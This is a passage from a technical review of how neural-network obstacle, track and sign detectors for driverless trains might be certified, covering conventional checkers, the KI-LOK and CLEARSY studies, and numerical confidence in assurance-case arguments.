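Language models learn from much the same text, so their figures do not carry over to a network paired with a hand-written program. The conventional channel is the Bremen design's best feature for independence. But both channels use cameras, and low contrast makes an obstacle harder for any camera-based software to find. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend adding radar and lidar. This would probably make the channels more independent than another camera module would, because lidar supplies its own light and can detect a dark figure at night. Some shared causes of failure would remain, since a small, distant object is difficult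 for every sensor to detect.

### What EN 50129 accepts

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge a further obstacle to certification. Under EN 50129, redundancy counts as protection only against random hardware faults, not against design faults, software faults or the results of imperfect training. Two relays from different batches are unlikely to wear out in the same hour, but a trained network's misses are systematic.

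The group therefore concludes that the current railway standards alone are not enough to certify the detector. It relies on UL 4600 and, in the later report, also on ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when a system works as built but does not perform well enough. Under these standards, a maker can include errors from imperfect training in the analysis, but applying the standards does not make those errors independent.

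The group also uses a rule from EN 50129 to simplify the fifth step. It argues that because each of the three modules fails less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, the system need not detect a simultaneous fault in all of them. But if EN 50129 does not accept redundancy as protection against missed obstacles, an assessor could reasonably object to applying this rule to them.

### The cost in false stops

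The voting rule reduces missed obstacles but increases false alarms, because any one of the six channels can stop the train. The Bremen model assumes ten processing cycles a second, so the six channels together produce 216,000 outputs an hour. If each channel gave a false alarm on 0.015 per cent of images, the rate the SMIRK pedestrian detector achieved in simulation with its guard switched on, there would be about 32 false alarms an hour. To limit them to one in 1,000 hours, each channel could give a false alarm on only about one in 216 million images.

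In practice, a designer would probably require the detector to report an obstacle in several successive images before the train brakes. This removes brief false alarms, but it also delays the response to real obstacles and could filter out some that are detected only intermittently. The miss rate in the calculation would then have to refer to the whole sequence of images.

Peleska and colleagues suggest another remedy for the future, in which two of the three modules are enough to declare the track clear. A false alarm from one module would no longer stop the train. However, two modules that miss the same obstacle would now be enough to cause a collision. There are three possible pairs, so with a 4 per cent miss rate per channel the hazard rate would be about

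2/24 × 3 × 0.0016² = 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

To meet the limit, each channel could miss at most about 2.5 per cent of obstacles. In 2023 the group judged from the literature that neither kind of channel could yet get below 2 per cent, which leaves very little margin, and none for shared misses.

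## Checking a network's output with conventional software

The Bremen calculation requires a miss rate for every detector and independent errors across detectors. Checking the network's output with a short conventional program avoids both requirements. The network outputs its answer together with something the program can check, and the train acts only on answers that pass. Engineers develop this program, the safety controller, to a high SIL under the ordinary railway standards, and the safety claim depends only on the controller. A poor network causes more rejected answers and more stops but should not make the train less safe.

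### Finding an answer and checking it

The pattern comes from research on self-driving cars. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) relies on an answer being easier to check than to find. For example, checking a completed sudoku takes a minute and no skill, even if solving it took an hour.

Aircraft makers have long used a related idea. The Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not enough for cars, where perception is harder than control. A backup controller that gets its list of obstacles from the same neural network as the main controller is no more trustworthy than that network.

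They also considered giving the backup a simplified perception system. Such a monitor should be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), tolerant (it intervenes only when there is danger) and sensitive (it prevents accidents in a wide range of conditions). It can hardly be all three in snow. A simple monitor could brake whenever more than a set share of laser readings come from something close, but a threshold low enough to detect a motorcycle would also make it brake for snowflakes, and raising the threshold could make it fail to brake for the motorcycle. Software that can distinguish the two is probably too complex to verify.

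Under certified control, the main software, which may include neural networks, submits a certificate to a monitor, containing the proposed action and the sensor readings that justify it. The monitor only checks whether the readings support the action and does not interpret the scene. The sensor is meant to sign each reading cryptographically, so that the main software can select readings but cannot alter or invent them.

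Their main example uses lidar to show that the lane ahead is free. The monitor checks three things:

1. No reading comes from anything closer than the stopping distance.
2. The readings extend to both sides, the top and the bottom of the lane's cross-section.
3. Neighbouring readings are no farther apart than a set limit.

If all three hold, any obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps would have intercepted at least one beam and produced a reading that was too close. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code performs these checks, and used an automatic theorem prover to confirm the geometric step for rows of up to about 100 readings.

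The main software removes reflections from snow before it submits the certificate. If it also removes reflections from a fallen branch by mistake, the remaining reflections have too wide a gap between them, and the monitor rejects the certificate. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the software that prepares the certificate has 2,162, most of them in libraries.

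The guarantee does not cover objects that are narrow in one direction, such as a thin pole, and the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock. In the published code, the permitted gaps and the edges of the lane come with the certificate. A product would have to set fixed limits on the gaps inside the monitor, because otherwise faulty software could submit a limit of ten metres and pass the check. It would also need a separate check of the lane's position.

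A railway version would be more demanding. Neighbouring beams could be at most 0.05 degrees apart to rule out an obstacle half a metre across at 600 metres. The certificate consists of reflections, so there also has to be something beyond the stopping distance to reflect the beams. On an embankment with open sky behind it, there may be no reflections to submit, even though the track is clear.

### Lane lines are weaker evidence

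Jackson and colleagues built a second certificate for lane markings in camera images. The main software submits the image and the two lines it has found. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart (12 feet on an American freeway), then uses standard edge detection to check that the image contains markings where the software placed the lines.

The monitor caught several wrong lane lines in recordings from openpilot, a driver-assistance system that finds lanes with a neural network. The monitor also rejected correct lines when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a product.

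Bright lines on a concrete barrier can also look like lane markings. Jackson and colleagues reproduced this by raising one strip of tape above the floor. From the camera's position it looked like an ordinary lane line, and they needed lidar to show that it was not on the ground. They call the lane-line certificate inherently less trustworthy than the lidar certificate. A laser reading, unlike a camera pixel, is physical evidence that the space in front of the sensor is empty.

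### The "track free" study

The French company CLEARSY applied the pattern to trains in a study for the International Union of Railways, which Henon presented in Beijing in July 2025. The system reports how far the track ahead is free, or zero if it cannot confirm any free track. It works in four steps:

1. A network receives the image from one front camera and marks the path of the track.
2. The safety controller takes the image from a second camera and looks for the edges of rails, but only along the lines that the network has marked.
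3. The controller checks that the path could be real track, with parallel rails 1,435 millimetres apart (the standard gauge) and no impossible curves or slopes.
4. It calculates the distance to the end of the confirmed path.

The network is a U-Net, a common design for labelling image pixels. CLEARSY trained it from scratch on 650 images from the computer game Microsoft Train Simulator, and it reached about 90 per cent accuracy. Henon calls the training set a bit small and unbalanced. These figures would be disqualifying in most safety arguments, but here they affect only how often the train can proceed. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) states that safety relies solely on the controller. The safe.trAIn project could not show that the gap between real and synthetic images was harmless, but CLEARSY does not need to show this for the network's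 training images.

The safety demonstration is a chain of properties. The top one, P1, is that the reported distance is never greater than the true free distance, so that the train can stop before the first obstacle. P1 follows from four others:

- **P2:** A path that the controller accepts really is free track.
- **P2th:** The geometrical formulas for the distance are correct.
- **P2code:** The program implements the formulas without errors.
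- **P2hard:** The program runs on a platform that protects it against memory faults and compiler errors.

Engineers break each of these down further until they reach properties that the design ensures or conditions that somebody else has to meet, such as maintenance staff keeping the cameras aligned.

The railway standards were written for claims like P2code and P2hard, which correspond to the software and hardware goals in the door-release example. An assessor can judge them in the usual way. P2th requires accurate measurement of the image as well as correct formulas. Suppose the camera's focal length is equivalent to 2,000 pixels and the controller estimates distance from the apparent gap between the rails. At 600 metres, the rails are 4.8 pixels apart in the image. If the controller measures one pixel too few, it calculates 759 metres, and P1 is false. Henon acknowledges that the cameras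 had no zoom and that accuracy at long range was poor.

The second camera is there to reveal faults, since a path from one camera's image fits the rails in the other's only if both cameras work and point in the right direction. But on a long straight, the rails look almost the same from one minute to the next, so a frozen image could still match. Jackson and colleagues' lane-line monitor guards against this by rejecting any image more than 0.8 seconds old.

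### Can an obstacle leave both rails visible?

P2 depends on Henon's premise that only free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart in front of the train. This premise is about the world, so no proof about code can establish it, and it is false for some of the obstacles that matter most.

The premise works well for anything lying across the rails. A fallen tree, a landslide, a car on a level crossing or another train interrupts both lines, so the confirmed path ends there. But a suitcase, a dog or a person lying lengthwise between the rails may leave both lines intact.

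Even someone standing up can do so. Suppose the camera is 2.5 metres above straight, level track, midway between the rails. The rails converge towards the horizon in the image, so an object between them hides a rail only if it is tall enough to reach the narrow part of the picture. For an upright box of width *w* and height *h* in metres, standing in the middle of the track, the condition is

*h* ≥ 2.5 × (1 − *w* / 1.435)

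A child 0.35 metres wide and 1.2 metres tall hides no part of the rails, because a child of that width would have to be 1.89 metres tall to do so. The controller therefore finds two unbroken lines with the correct spacing and accepts the path. An adult 0.5 metres wide and 1.75 metres tall does hide a short stretch of rail, but that stretch is much farther away than the adult. If the adult stands 100 metres ahead, the hidden stretch begins at 287 metres, so the controller would report nearly three times the true free distance.

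A person is more likely to hide a rail from the camera on a curve or when the camera is mounted lower. But a train is about three metres wide, so someone standing just outside the rails is in its way without hiding either rail.

CLEARSY's controller is closer to Jackson and colleagues' lane-line check than to their lidar check. It confirms that rails are visible, but the safety case uses this as evidence that the space above them is empty. The controller could also examine the surface between the rails, but ballast, leaves, shadows and level crossings all look different from one another, and a rule to distinguish them from obstacles would reintroduce the specification gap. A lidar check of the whole space that the train will occupy would be more convincing.

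Neighbouring tracks are a further problem because they are also parallel lines with the correct gauge. If the network marks the track next to the train's own, the controller needs other information, such as the position of the points, to reject it. Henon mentions only that P1 involves "some details in case of multiple tracks".

Henon describes the study as a proof of concept and says that a real system would combine several kinds of sensor. The presentation includes no figures for how often the controller rejects free track or accepts occupied track. The study therefore shows how to organise such a safety argument, but P2 still needs evidence and, as stated, a different check.

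### KI-LOK and the shunting signs

The German project KI-LOK ran from April 2021 to September 2024. Its partners were the train-control supplier Hitachi Rail (formerly Thales), two software companies, a Fraunhofer institute and Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. Their case study was a freight locomotive that moves through a shunting yard without a driver controlling it.

*Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb* (Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach, 2024), the Düsseldorf group's final report, concludes that nobody can define mathematically what it means to detect obstacles correctly. The group therefore used proof only for the software around the network and tested the network itself. It also built a checker for signs, whose appearance is standardised.

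Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, chose three round signs that look alike. A bar divides each sign in half, and the angle of the bar determines the meaning. Sh0, with a horizontal bar, means stop. Sh1, with a bar at 45 degrees, and Wn7, with a vertical bar, allow the train to pass.

The network, a YOLOv8 detector, outputs the type of sign and a box around it. The checker cuts out this part of the image, converts it to greyscale and traces the outlines in it. It accepts the sign only if it finds two separate shapes that

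- differ in area by no more than 20 per cent;
- are neither too small nor too large for the box;
- point in nearly the same direction;
- are within 18 degrees of the angle for that type of sign.

The permitted ranges of angles do not overlap. To accept a stop sign as Sh1, the checker would have to mismeasure the sign's angle by at least 27 degrees. One check takes about 0.7 milliseconds, less than the network takes.

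There were no public images of these signs to test with, so Roßbach and Leuschel made their own. They took a few pictures of signs, varied their size, sharpness, brightness and noise, and pasted one to four of them onto photographs taken from trains. In *Certified control for train sign classification* (2025), they repeated the test on a larger set of images, with backgrounds from the project partners' own videos. The table gives the counts from this later test for three sizes of network. A false detection means that the network reported a sign that was not there or gave a sign the wrong type.

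| Network | False detections before the check | After | Correct detections before | After | Correct detections rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 17,440 | 1 | 40,563 | 32,902 | 18.9% |
| Small | 3,044 | 1 | 49,052 | 39,843 | 18.8% |
| Medium | 10,135 | 0 | 41,598 | 37,793 | 9.1% |

The checker eliminated nearly all the false detections, whichever network produced them, and rejected between a tenth and a fifth of the correct ones. In the 2023 test, it accepted five of about 14,000 false detections and rejected 10 to 15 per cent of the correct ones.

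These counts are encouraging, but they do not give the rate of the most dangerous error, in which the network labels a stop sign as Sh1. They combine all false detections, and an arbitrary patch of background is much easier to reject than a mislabelled stop sign. All the test signs also come from a small number of originals, so the thousands of images provide little evidence about bent, dirty or half-hidden signs.

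#### A correct program with an imperfect rule

A correct checker can still pass false positives, although Roßbach and Leuschel write that it will remove them all. One of the false detections that passed their checker in 2023 met every condition for Sh0, but the image showed something else. The program had worked as intended, and the fault was in the rule. A stricter limit on the angle would have caught this case but would also have rejected more real signs.

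They had not yet proved the prototype correct but considered such a proof trivial. That may be true of the comparisons in the program. But the proof would assume that the outline detection works, and that code comes from OpenCV, a general image-processing library. A supplier who wants a high SIL would also have to develop or qualify that part to railway standards.

The rules also need checking. As printed in both papers, two of the conditions compare the area of a shape with the height or width of the image, but an area and a length can't be meaningfully compared. This is presumably an error in writing down a sensible rule, but a proof that the code matches the printed text would only show that the code contains the same error.

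#### Missed signs

The checker examines only what the network reports. In the 2023 test, the networks found 52 to 61 per cent of the signs, and 47 to 52 per cent remained after the check. Roßbach and Leuschel leave missed signs to other measures, chiefly a map of the yard. If the map shows a sign where the network reports none, the train can act as if there were a stop sign.

### The formal model of the shunting train

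The Düsseldorf group examined the locomotive's control software with the B method, in which engineers describe a system using sets and logic. Railway suppliers have used B for more than 25 years. The group's model has three parts: the yard with its points, signals and obstacles; the perception system; and the steering system, which decides how far the train may move. The model represents perception by its possible results, such as a correct detection, a wrong permission signal or a missed signal, and contains no neural network.

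A program called ProB then explores the states that the model can reach and looks for violations of the safety properties. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) verified the steering system in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, on the assumption that perception works perfectly. This rules out mistakes in the steering logic as a cause of accidents in the model, so any accident there must come from a perception error. The verification does not measure how often perception errors occur.

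To estimate the risk with imperfect perception, the group assigned a probability to each type of error and ran many random simulations. It guessed these probabilities by hand, so the accuracy of the simulated accident rates depends on how accurate the guesses were.

#### A simulation with the real network

In 2024, Gruteser and colleagues used the real network and checker instead of guesses. At each step, the program selects a video image that matches the train's position and the state of the signals in the model. The network's answer then determines what happens next. In a quarter of the steps, something in the yard changes, such as a signal, and in the others the train moves.

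They also added a safety shield, a set of rules in the formal model that blocks unsafe actions. The shield has a map of the signals. It ignores any signal that the network reports in the wrong place, and it stops the train if the network reports nothing where a signal should be. They ran 500 simulations with each combination:

| Protection | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
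|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker only | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Shield only | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |
| Shield and checker, but stop signals skip the check | 80.4% | 247.0 |

The unprotected train was safe because it hardly moved. The network kept reporting stop signals that did not exist, and the train halted at the first one.

More importantly, adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe. The drop from 82.8 to 63.0 per cent is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error with 500 runs is about four percentage points. Gruteser and colleagues traced the drop to correct detections that the checker had rejected. The network would first report a permission signal, and the shield would let the train proceed. When the signal then changed to stop, the network detected the change, but the checker rejected the detection, so the train continued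 under the earlier permission.

The checker was found to have particular difficulty with stop signals, possibly because of its published rules. These allow the directions of a sign's two halves to differ by up to 20 per cent of the measured angle. That is 9 degrees for a sign measured at 45 degrees, but only 0.4 degrees for a horizontal bar measured at 2 degrees. If the program follows the printed rule, the horizontal stop sign has to pass a much stricter test than the signs that let the train proceed.

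Whatever its cause, a rejection is safe only if the train responds by stopping. The train brakes if the checker rejects "the track is free", but rejecting "there is a stop signal" removes a reason to brake. A safety controller should therefore check the answers that permit movement and accept restrictive answers unchecked. The last row of the table shows this arrangement, which recovers most of the loss. The remaining difference from the shield alone is within the margin of error, so the experiment shows no benefit from the checker once the train has a map of the signals.

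The rates do not predict accidents in a real yard, where signals do not change every few seconds and a product would use a better network. Still, almost one run in five was dangerous even in the best arrangement that allowed the train to move. Gruteser and colleagues attribute this to signals the network missed, and conclude that a map of signal positions is not enough protection. The shield also depends on a correct map and an accurate train position, so both would need their own safety arguments.

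### SAFEXPLAIN

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU project that began in October 2022, supervises the network without relying on evidence from the network itself. The project's interim report, *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on the EU research portal CORDIS, describes monitors that estimate whether a prediction can be trusted. They check for inputs unlike the training data, familiar-looking inputs on which the network is unreliable, and images with too little information, such as those in which two people overlap. The project also designed separate architectures for networks that only add information, networks that intervene in safety management, and networks that perform the safety function themselves.

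SAFEXPLAIN's railway case concerns people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the doors. *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (SAFEXPLAIN, 2023) says that the Spanish research centre IKERLAN was preparing the case with simulated inputs and outputs. In October 2025 the project released its software with "toy" examples, including one from rail (SAFEXPLAIN, 2025). The project has not published a final evaluation of the railway case, so there are no error rates to compare with those from KI-LOK.

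Such monitors are easier to add to an existing detector than a certificate, but they support a weaker safety claim. The detector can still give a wrong answer on a familiar image, and the monitor may itself be a learned component, like the SMIRK guard that rejected the construction worker.

### Which tasks are easier to check than to solve

Henon concludes that the method works best for problems that are easier to verify than to solve. Whether a railway task meets this condition depends largely on whether the network can output the evidence for its answer.

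Reading signals and finding rails are both well suited to checking with conventional software, because the difficult part of each task is the search, which the network does. For a signal, the network outputs a particular sign and its location, so the checker needs to examine only that part of the image. Standards fix the sign's shape, so engineers can write a rule for it. They can also write rules for rails, because the gauge is fixed and the limits on curves and slopes are known.

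Obstacle detection is hard to check with conventional software, at least when it relies on cameras. A report of an obstacle includes a location to check, but safety doesn't depend on checking it. The dangerous error is a false "no obstacle", which gives the checker no particular place to examine. Jackson and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in the mathematical problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure. A list of matching points proves that they do, but to confirm that they don't, a checker seems to have to try every possible match.

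Lidar partly overcomes this because a set of reflections can cover the whole space in front of the train and show that it is empty. A checker can then confirm that the space contains nothing larger than a certain size, without a definition of "person" or "tree". Without such definitions, however, it would also stop the train for a harmless object such as a plastic bag.

When the pattern fits, it supports a stronger claim than a statistical method such as conformal prediction, whose guarantee is an average over many images. The controller tests each answer separately, and its rule applies equally to unusual and ordinary images. The check also requires no assumption about how the network's errors are distributed.

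### What the pattern costs in availability

Every rejected correct answer causes a delay. The KI-LOK checker rejected 9 to 19 per cent of correct detections per image. Like missed obstacles, these rejections tend to recur in successive images, so the train may have to stop in front of a sign that repeatedly fails the check because of its angle or the lighting.

The effect of a missing free-track confirmation depends on how much confirmed track the train has beyond its braking distance. A train at 120 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 556 metres to stop. If the controller has just confirmed 1,000 metres, the train can travel for 13 seconds without another confirmation before it has to brake. If the controller has confirmed only 600 metres, the train has 1.3 seconds. Relying on this reserve assumes that nobody steps onto the track in the meantime.

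P1 limits a train's speed because the reported distance can never exceed the distance visible to the camera. Where a curve or a cutting hides everything beyond 200 metres, a train can travel at no more than 72 km/h if it must always be able to stop within the confirmed distance. Drivers today often go too fast to stop for an obstacle they see, so a railway that applied P1 everywhere would be safer than it is now, but considerably slower.

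Weather can cause the software to reject more of the network's outputs. It may fail to detect rails covered by snow, just as Jackson and colleagues' monitor failed to detect lane markings that were worn or hidden by traffic. After a rejection, a GoA 4 train has to wait or call for remote assistance.

An operator can reduce the number of rejections by improving the network, without affecting the safety claim, because the controller stays the same. Loosening the controller's tolerances is quicker and cheaper. Roßbach and Leuschel note that the tolerances can be adjusted in either direction, but they are part of the safety case, so every change to them needs a new assessment.

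## Measuring confidence in the argument itself

CLEARSY's safety demonstration depends on P2, the claim that a path the controller accepts is free track. A diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) can show that the top claim rests on P2, but not how confident an assessor should be in P2, because the diagram looks the same whether a claim is backed by thirty test images or thirty thousand.

Some researchers assign confidence values to the claims in a safety argument diagram, and others look for reasons each claim might be false. Most of their examples concern road signs, and none comes from a railway safety case. One example, which Siemens Mobility set as a challenge, uses artificial points in a square.

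### From test results to an opinion

Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, start by writing the safety claim as a contract:

for every input *i*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

*A* stands for the assumptions about the surroundings, *M* for the learned model and *G* for the guarantee. Whenever the assumptions hold, the model's output must satisfy the guarantee. Any real network will sometimes violate this contract, so its rate of compliance is estimated, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.

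For this they use subjective logic, in which an opinion about a claim consists of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- belief *b*, the weight of evidence for the claim;
- disbelief *d*, the weight of evidence against it;
- uncertainty *u*, the weight that the evidence leaves uncommitted;
- base rate *a*, the probability to assume without any evidence, often 0.5.

The first three always add up to 1. If *r* observations support the claim and *s* contradict it, then

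*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

and the expected value is *b* + *a* × *u*. A detector that finds 9 of 10 obstacles gets an uncertainty of 0.17, and one that finds 900 of 1,000 gets 0.002, although both have a recall of 90 per cent. Each opinion also corresponds to a probability curve over the possible true rates, from which engineers can read a lower bound.

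In Herd and colleagues' example, a car drives itself on the motorway and must hand control back to the driver at roadworks. They trained a standard image classifier on German traffic signs, and it recognised 500 of 510 construction signs. This gives a belief of 0.977, a disbelief of 0.020 and an uncertainty of 0.004. The expected value is 97.9 per cent, and the lower end of the 95 per cent credible interval is 96.4 per cent.

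The claim in the diagram is that the network classifies *each* construction sign correctly, and ten misses refute that. The opinion, however, is about the share of signs recognised, so a belief of 0.977 does not mean that the network is 97.7 per cent likely to be good enough. That probability depends on the recall required. If the required recall were 99 per cent, the same test result would imply a chance of less than 2 per cent that the network meets it.

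### When an assumption may be false

The test result applies only while the camera works properly and the weather stays within the specified limits. Herd and colleagues therefore split the top claim into a sufficiency claim, which covers operation when these assumptions hold, and a resilience claim, which covers operation when they don't.

| Claim | Basis | *b* | *d* | *u* | Expected value | Lower bound |
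|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: the network recognises the signs | 500 of 510 signs | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 97.9% | 96.4% |
| Assumptions: camera and weather are as specified | Judged "very likely true with high confidence" | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 91.1% | 78.0% |
| Resilience: otherwise, the system notices and switches itself off | No information | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 2.5% |
| Top claim: the function does not miss construction signs | Deduced from the other three | 0.890 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 98.0% | 89.6% |

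The last row comes from conditional deduction, which extends an ordinary rule of probability to opinions:

P(safe) = P(assumptions hold) × P(safe if they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(safe if they fail)

With these inputs, the operation amounts to a weighted average, in which the sufficiency claim has a weight of 0.911 and the resilience claim the remaining 0.089. The belief is therefore 0.911 × 0.977 = 0.890, and nearly all of the final uncertainty of 0.092 comes from the resilience claim. Testing thousands more signs would therefore hardly help, but evidence about how the system behaves with a dirty camera would.

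The expected value of 98.0 per cent is odd, however, because it is higher than that of any of the three claims behind it. Putting their expected values into the formula gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or 93.6 per cent. The published figure fits only if the base rate is about 0.98 instead of 0.5. Subjective logic's formula for deriving a conclusion's base rate from the two conditional opinions does give 0.98 here. Since there is no evidence about resilience, this value comes entirely from the tests with a working camera. Using it amounts to assuming that the system is as safe with a broken camera as with a working one. With a base rate of 0.5, the lower bound for the top claim would be about 80 per cent instead of 89.6.

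### Counting use outside the scope as failure

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, assume the worst instead. Their basic formula is

*p*(unsafe) ≤ *p*(test) × (1 − *p*(out)) + *p*(out)

where *p*(test) is an upper confidence bound on the rate of dangerous failures in testing, and *p*(out) is the probability that the component is working outside its intended scope. Nobody can test representatively outside the scope, so every such use counts as a dangerous failure. By this rule, the construction-sign system would be expected to work in only 0.911 × 0.979, or 89 per cent, of cases.

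Their own example is a car that has to recognise German stop signs. It may miss at most 0.2 per cent of them without a warning, and the maker must show this with 99.99 per cent confidence. On 100,000 test images with stop signs, the network has to miss fewer than 149. But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. If this affects 0.05 per cent of uses, the test has to show a lower miss rate:

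(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

Kläs and colleagues then add further factors one at a time. In the table, each row includes the ones above it.

| Factor added | Highest miss rate the test may leave possible |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses fall outside the scope | 0.15% |
| A monitor flags at least 30% of the misses | 0.21% |
| A GPS check catches 49.5% of the uses outside the scope | 0.25% |
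| 0.1% of the test images have wrong labels | 0.15% |

The monitor flagged 85 of about 200 misses, or 42 per cent, but the sample is so small that the maker may claim only 30 per cent. Wrong labels alone would reduce the permitted number of misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64.

The basic formula never gives a result below *p*(out), however good the network is. If one obstacle in 200 appeared outside the operational design domain (ODD) of a driverless train, that would use up half of safe.trAIn's allowance of 1 per cent. Kläs and colleagues recommend monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, but they doubt that a maker should claim a figure for how well these monitors work, because there is no representative collection of unfamiliar inputs to test them on. Engineers can, however, work out how often a GPS check will be right.

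A failure probability makes sense even for software whose faults are all systematic. Some faults will remain in any learned component, and the probability is the chance that a situation in service triggers one of them. It therefore depends on which situations occur in service and how often.

### Weighting errors by how often they matter

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, build this into the estimate with an operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in service. They divide all possible inputs into small cells, estimate the share of wrong answers λᵢ in each cell, and weight it by the probability *Opᵢ* that the next input falls there:

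λ = *Op*₁λ₁ + *Op*₂λ₂ + … + *Op*ₘλₘ

The earlier example of a detector that misses more obstacles at night than by day is a simple case with two cells.

Zhao and colleagues use much smaller cells, so all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. They can then test many slight variations of each input without labelling each one by hand. Their running example is the Siemens Mobility challenge, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes. If the points were traffic lights, the dangerous error would be classifying a red one as green.

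*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method and reports results for this example. Across 62,500 cells, the average error rate is 0.30 per cent when all cells are weighted equally and 0.49 per cent when they are weighted by the profile. The second figure is higher because many points lie near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

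On the ordinary test set, the same network got 1.8 per cent of the points wrong, nearly four times the weighted estimate. One possible reason is how the method treats cells that contain no data. Nobody knows the correct answer there, so the method assumes it is the answer the network gives most often. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts it as right. Dong and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption if there are whole regions where the network performs badly. A train's detector that always misses one kind of obstacle could have such a region.

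The paper's confidence bound also needs checking. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.4899 per cent, barely above its estimate of 0.4891 per cent. Its formula uses the square root of the variance, and with the variance in its table, the upper bound should be about 0.88 per cent. Either the variance column contains standard deviations or the published bound is too low.

The method becomes much harder with photographs, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues compress the images to 8 or 16 numbers each and evaluate only a sample of the cells. They also need data that reflect the operational profile, but developers usually collect similar amounts of every category. To use the method for obstacle detection, a railway would have to know how often people, trees and cars appear on the track in each kind of weather, and it has few such events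 to count.

### An illustration: one claim about a track detector

The following example applies subjective logic to a railway, using invented numbers. The claim is that the train never relies on a wrong track position within 600 metres, and the target is 99 per cent.

Suppose the track detector marks the right track in 472 of 473 independent test scenes. By the earlier calculation of the test burden, one failure in 473 is just enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The resulting opinion has a belief of 0.994, a disbelief of 0.002 and an uncertainty of 0.004, with an expected value of 99.6 per cent.

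The test assumes a clean and correctly aligned camera. Suppose random checks in service find the camera in this state 95 times out of 100. The expected value of the assumption is then (95 + 1) / (100 + 2), or 94.1 per cent. The result for the whole claim depends on what happens the rest of the time:

| If the camera is dirty or misaligned | Expected value of the claim |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows; base rate derived from the tests with a good camera | 99.6% |
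| A monitor stopped the train in 45 of 50 trials | 98.9% |
| Nobody knows; base rate 0.5 | 96.7% |
| The train is assumed to use a wrong position every time | 93.7% |

Only the first row reaches the target, and it describes a railway that has never investigated the problem. If the railway then tested a monitor and found that it worked nine times out of ten, the result would fall to 98.9 per cent. A method that gives a better result when less is known is unsuitable for a safety case, so the maker should use the worst-case row until it has evidence for a better one. On that basis, the camera would have to be clean and aligned at least 99.4 per cent of the time, and testing more scenes could not compensate for a lower figure.

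### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false. For example, the track detector's annotators might have marked the neighbouring track in some test images, or all 473 scenes might show dry summer days. A defeater applies to one particular claim, unlike an AI safety concern such as "inaccurate labels", which applies to almost any network.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, make the search for defeaters a required step. In their method, Assurance 2.0, assessors work in this order:

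1. They check the logic. Each claim must follow from the claims below it, together with a "sideclaim" that states when the step is valid, for example that a list of hazards is complete.
2. They look for defeaters. The developers must refute each one, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining doubt poses a negligible risk.
3. Only then may they put numbers on whatever uncertainty is left.

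The standard for the first two steps is that no credible new information would change the verdict. CLEARSY's P2 would fail the second step, because a child standing between the rails can leave both rails visible. A defeater like this is more useful than a reduced confidence score, since engineers can see from it what to change. But they will find it only if someone thinks of the child, which Assurance 2.0 can't guarantee.

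A simpler approach is to count defeaters. *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, from fortiss, describes a software tool that marks each goal in a GSN diagram with the number of defeaters ruled out, such as 15 of 29, and calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty from these counts. The count does not show whether the remaining 14 are trivial or fatal, and a team could improve its score by adding defeaters that are easy to refute.

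For the third step, Bloomfield and Rushby choose a calculation that suits the type of argument. If two different kinds of evidence support the same claim, they multiply the doubts. In their example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. The combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the confidence is 99.5 per cent. They then multiply this by their confidence that the two methods are independent and sufficient, which they put at 90 per cent, to get about 89.5 per cent.

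This calculation has the same weakness as the Bremen group's, which multiplied its detectors' miss rates in much the same way. If the code analysis only finds problems that testing would have found anyway, the two together give 95 per cent confidence, not 99.5. The sideclaim at least makes this doubt explicit, but it strangely brings the combined confidence down to 89.5 per cent, below the 95 per cent for testing alone. A maker who is this unsure about independence would do better to claim only the confidence from the stronger method.

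### Objections to numerical confidence

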